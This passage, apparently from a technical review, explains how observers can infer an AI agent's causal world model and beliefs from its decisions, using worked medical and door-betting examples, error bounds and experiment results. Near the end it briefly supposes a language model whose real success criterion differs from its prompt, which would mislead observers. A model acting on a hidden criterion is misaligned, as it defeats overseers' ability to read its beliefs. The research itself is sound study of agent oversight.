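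The printed formula is correct for the share of patients who would recover under both decisions, not for harm. The proof reaches the right expression for harm but then applies the wrong bounds to it. The error appears in the theorem and the proof in the conference proceedings, and the poster for *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* doesn't correct it. There doesn't seem to be a published correction.

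For two treatments that each cure 90% of patients, the printed bounds imply that choosing one over the other harms between 80% and 90% of patients, but the correct range is 0% to 10%. The error is only partly visible in the original example, because the printed and correct formulas both give a range of 0% to 40% for treatment 1 compared with treatment 0. For treatment 0 compared with treatment 1, the printed formula again gives 0% to 40%, but the correct range is 20% to 60%.

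The paper's broader claim holds after the correction, because an observer can still learn something about the harm an AI believes it causes. A grounded AI that wants patients to recover prefers the treatment with the higher cure rate, so the lower bound on the harm it believes that treatment causes is always zero. This means the observer can never prove that such an AI believes its choice harms anyone. The upper bound is more useful. If the treatment cures 95% of patients, the AI can't believe that it harms more than 5% of them.

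### The bounds side by side

Where a row gives two gaps, the first is for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and the second is for the reverse. The gaps apply to the original example, with patients on the second drug.

| Assumption | Bound | What an observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding | −0.4 and −0.8 | Either treatment is possible |
| Beliefs within 0.1 of the truth | −0.6 and −0.9 (by sampling, −0.55 and −0.88) | Either is possible; a prediction survives if the exact gap was above 0.2 |
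| AI ignores differences up to $\lambda$ | −0.4 and −0.8 | Either is possible; a prediction needs a gap above $\lambda$ |
| AI's goal counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 and −0.82 | No records could rule out a treatment |
| The same, and it counts at least 90% of failures as failures | −0.46 and −0.82 | Either is possible; other records could rule one out |
| No link between the AI's goal and recovery | −1 and −1 | Nothing |
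| Fever accounts for all confounding (invented figures) | 0.35 and −0.65 | The AI won't choose treatment 0 |
| Exact grounding, counterfactual fairness | An interval of width 1 that includes 0 | Neither that the AI believes it is unfair nor that it believes it is nearly fair |
| Exact grounding, direct discrimination | An interval of width 1 to 2 that includes 0 | At most, that the AI doesn't believe in a strong effect in one direction |
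| Exact grounding, harm (corrected) | From $\max\{0, p_0 - p\}$ to $\min\{p_0, 1-p\}$ | The most harm the AI can believe it causes, and the least if the baseline cures more patients |

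## Agents tested on many goals or environments: recovering the world model

An observer who has only seen the medical AI treat ordinary patients can't tell which treatment it will prefer once everyone takes a second drug. The observer would know much more after testing the AI in many wards, each with a different change to the patients, and finding that it chose well in all of them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved more generally that an agent that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They also proved that an observer can work out this model from the agent's decisions.

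### Doing well in every ward

Richens and Everitt measure a decision by its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The changes they consider include setting a variable to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, flipping it from yes to no, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has happened but gets no chance to practise.

Suppose an observer knows the agent's utility function and its optimal policy under every such mixture. Then, for almost all decision problems the theorem covers, the observer can determine which variables affect which, and the joint probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ instead of zero, the observer gets an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

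The theorem has two other conditions. The best decision must depend on the environment, because otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about it. The decision also must not change anything that affects the utility. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, but treating one usually doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like treatment, because the condition mainly simplifies the proof.

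The phrase "almost all" excludes coincidental exceptions. For example, if a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, an agent that cares only about the average will never reveal what it knows about that variable.

### Reading a probability from a change of decision

The proof relies on finding the point where the agent is indifferent between two decisions. For example, a doctor might have to decide whether to admit patients or send them home. Admitting a patient is worth 7 points more than sending them home if they have a complication, and 3 points less if they don't. She can't see complications, so she admits patients when she thinks the chance of one is above 30%. We want to know $p$, the probability she assigns to a complication in patients who take a certain drug.

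If everyone takes the drug and she admits them all, we learn only that $p$ is above 30%. We can find $p$ by varying the fraction $q$ of patients who take the drug and giving the rest a treatment that always prevents complications. She knows $q$ but not who got which treatment. The overall chance of a complication is $qp$. If she starts admitting patients when $q$ reaches 50%, we know that $0.5p = 0.3$, so $p$ is 60%.

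We can do the same for patients who don't take the drug. If she switches at 75%, she puts their chance of a complication at 40%, so in her decisions she treats the drug as a cause of complications. Repeating this for every variable gives the whole causal model.

A doctor with some regret may switch early or late. If her choices are never more than half a point worse than the best ones, she could switch at any overall chance between 25% and 35%. A switch at $q = 50\%$ would show only that $p$ is between 50% and 70%. Halving the allowed regret would halve the width of this range.

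Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, and showed that it can recover causal models from an agent's decisions. But the full theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't see. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

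### Betting on a stiff door

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the agent's goal. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal up to a certain depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

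Suppose a hospital robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure asks the robot to make ten attempts and do one of the following:

- start with a push, then open the door at most $k$ times in the ten attempts
- start by waiting, then open the door more than $k$ times in the ten attempts

The robot's first move doesn't count as an attempt. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its first move is a bet on the number of successes.

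| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Wait |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Wait |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Push |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Push |

The observer increases $k$ until the robot starts with a push, which happens at 3. This is the median number of successes, so the observer estimates that the door opens $3/10$ of the time. (The published algorithm subtracts a half from $k$ first, which would give 25%. The proof of the general error bound doesn't.)

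A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might already push at $k = 2$, because a 38% chance of success is more than 0.6 times 62%. It couldn't push at $k = 1$ or wait at $k = 3$, so the estimate would be either 20% or 30%.

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, and the opening move adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For an agent with failure rate $\delta$ on goals up to depth $N$, Richens and colleagues prove that

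$$\left|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1 - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(N-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the robot is perfect, the error for the door is at most 14 percentage points with ten attempts and 1.4 points with 1,000. Even if the robot has only a tenth of the best possible chance of achieving its goals, the error is below 5 points with 1,000 attempts. In that many attempts, the number of successes will almost certainly be close to 300, so a robot would have to be badly wrong about the door to bet on more than 400.

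Rare events are harder to recover. A door that opens 5% of the time has a 60% chance of staying shut for all ten attempts, so a perfect robot would bet on no successes, and the estimate would be zero. An agent that handles only short goals therefore doesn't need to know about rare events, which in medicine include many serious side effects.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of the environment and can reach any state from any other. A ward where patients can die doesn't satisfy the second assumption.

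### What the experiment recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 outcomes in each state. In this version, the agent chooses between goals such as succeeding $n$ times in a row and failing $k$ times in a row. The agents learned a model of the environment from random exploration and planned with it, while the algorithm received only their choices.

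These are the average errors in the recovered transition probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of training:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered model. The algorithm still worked well for agents with low average failure rates.

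Increasing the goals' depth beyond 50 reduced the error much less, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own beliefs. The algorithm seems to have recovered those beliefs, including the mistakes. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 20% from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table. In 500 steps, the agent would get only about five tries, and the average error would be about 0.14.

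The test was easy because each agent planned with an explicit model. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works on an agent that learned its behaviour without building such a model.

### The true dynamics or the believed ones

The same answers from an agent can support a conclusion about the world or about the agent's beliefs, depending on what the observer assumes.

If a robot thinks that the door opens 60% of the time, it will wait until $k$ reaches 6 to switch bets. An observer who assumes that the robot is competent will conclude that the door opens about 60% of the time. Both the conclusion and the assumption are wrong. At $k = 5$, the robot bets on more than five successes, which has a 5% chance, even though the other bet has a 95% chance.

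Richens and colleagues show that the observer can replace competence with consistency. The agent's chance of success, as calculated from its own world model $\tilde P$, must then be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that $\tilde P$ allows:

$$P_{\tilde P}(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P_{\tilde P}(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

The algorithm and the error bound stay the same, but the result is now an estimate of the agent's subjective dynamics. The observer can conclude that the robot thinks the door opens 60% of the time, and can find out whether that belief is correct by watching the door.

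Of these methods, this one comes closest to measuring beliefs without assuming they are accurate. In principle, it would work on the aggressive doctor who thinks a drug has only a quarter of its true effect on tumours. We could have her bet on how many of ten simulated patients will have tumours below a certain size. Once we knew her beliefs, we could infer her real priorities from her ordinary decisions.

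But the observer has to control the agent's goal, as in Reddy and colleagues' tasks with known rewards. If the doctor cares about anything besides winning the bet, we may misread her beliefs from her choices. The same problem would arise if the sick man's wife bet on his recovery, because money is more useful to her if he recovers.

### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that pursues only immediate goals may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. If a robot wants the door open on the next step and pushes it instead of pulling, we learn that pushing works at least as well as pulling. Both could work 90% of the time or 1%. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

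The doctor who admits patients also makes a single decision, but we could work out the probability she gives to a complication because we knew the proportions in the mixture and could compare that probability with them. The robot's ten attempts also allow a comparison, because the observer can calculate how likely each number of successes would be for any given probability. An agent that looks one step ahead in a fixed environment does not allow such a comparison.

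### Many goals are not a substitute for many environments

An agent can achieve every goal in its own environment without knowing which variables cause which. If fever and high blood pressure always appear together on the day after treatment, the agent can predict both without knowing whether one causes the other. It needs to know this only if something changes one of them directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

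The medical AI could therefore pursue any goal among its ordinary patients and still have either of the two world models that disagree about the second drug. To find out which treatment it would choose for patients on that drug, we would have to change the test environment, as Richens and Everitt do.

### Preferences over interventions

Economists and computer scientists have also asked when a person's preferences reveal a causal model, without assuming that the model is correct or that the observer knows the person's goal. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) assumes that a person can rank all possible interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the patient has a fever, give the drug; otherwise do nothing".

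Causal beliefs show up as indifference. If a doctor is indifferent between giving a drug and giving the drug while also setting the patient's temperature to 37°C, she presumably thinks that the drug would bring it to 37°C anyway. For a patient in a given condition, Halpern and Piermont write this as

$$do(\text{drug},\ \text{temperature} = 37) \;\sim\; do(\text{drug}),$$

where $\sim$ means that she likes the two equally.

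They prove that a person's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when some causal model, probabilities and utilities explain them as maximising expected utility. In outline, the axioms require that:

- her rankings of combinations of interventions are consistent with one another
- she has no doubt about the causal rules themselves, only about the outside factors that feed into them
- every intervention leaves each other variable with some definite value
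- setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else
- causes don't run in circles

The causal model may still not be unique. A doctor who doesn't care about temperature would be indifferent to setting it to 37°C or 39°C, so her preferences couldn't show what she thinks the drug does to it. Halpern and Piermont prove that the preferences determine the model if and only if, in every situation that matters to her and for each intervention, exactly one value of each other variable passes the indifference test.

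Even then, we can learn only what she thinks the drug does in each situation, not how likely she thinks each situation is. Utility in this framework can depend on the outside factors, so we can double the probability of one situation, halve the utility of everything that happens in it and rescale the probabilities so they sum to one, without changing any of her preferences.

Related work uses other kinds of data. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives axioms under which preferences determine a unique graph of causes and effects. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) represents a person's causal beliefs through the choices they make after seeing different datasets.

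All these results require more than a log of decisions. A log records which option the doctor chose, but not how she ranks the others, and some of the interventions may be impossible to offer her. Richens and colleagues add that results like Halpern and Piermont's don't show that an agent has learned anything about its real environment, because we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

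### A goal for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) take this concern further in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They follow Dennett in treating goals and beliefs as a way to describe a system, and ask which systems we can describe as acting optimally. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, but not its goal or beliefs. To explain the system, the observer imagines an environment the system might believe it is in, together with a signal for success, and supposes that the system wants to succeed at least once.

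McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some imaginary problem of this kind. The simplest choice is an environment in which any other behaviour makes success impossible. For example, we could say that a thermostat believes it will fail forever unless it turns on the heating at exactly 18°C. This explanation fits perfectly but is useless, and they acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which descriptions are better than others. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the full mathematics.

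Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion by allowing agents to plan badly. Here every agent plans perfectly, and the ambiguity comes from its beliefs and goals, so assuming rationality doesn't remove it. The bets on the door avoid this ambiguity because the observer sets many goals and looks for one set of dynamics that explains the agent's choices under all of them.

McGregor and colleagues also describe how an agent's beliefs can look distorted when it needs only one success. Suppose its first move has a 90% chance of success. Action A would then make it succeed again if the first move succeeded, and action B would make it succeed if the first move failed. The agent can't tell which happened, but it should choose B, because A helps only when the agent has already succeeded. An observer might conclude that the agent thinks its first move probably failed, when it may know that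 the move probably succeeded.

### Language models and the cost of asking

Inferring a language model's world model from its choices would be useful because it doesn't require access to the model's internal workings. But neither Richens and Everitt nor Richens and colleagues tested their methods on a language model, and there are several obstacles to doing so.

One problem is the number of queries. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With goals of 100 attempts, trying every $k$ in turn could take 200,000 queries, though halving the range of possible values each time would reduce this to about 14,000. The agent only has to give its first action, not carry out the attempts. But an environment with 1,000 states and 5 actions has 5 million possible transitions, and a language model that browses the web faces far more states than that. An observer could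 ask only about the few transitions that matter most, such as the effect of the second drug.

The observer also has to be sure that the model is pursuing the goal in the prompt. Suppose training has made a model reluctant to push doors, so it always starts by waiting. The algorithm would infer that the model believes the door always opens. Swapping the opening moves would expose this error, because the model would then appear to believe that the door never opens. It would be harder to detect a model whose criterion for success differed from the prompt's.

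Mistakes in reasoning can look like false beliefs too. A language model might correctly estimate that the door opens 30% of the time but miscalculate the chance that it opens more than three times in ten attempts. The theorem allows for some mistakes through $\delta$, but it assumes that the agent always gives the same answer to the same question, while language models usually choose their words partly at random.

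Researchers have found more direct evidence by looking inside language models. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study of a small model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. This shows that the model keeps track of the board, but Richens and colleagues distinguish such a representation from a model of how actions change the world.
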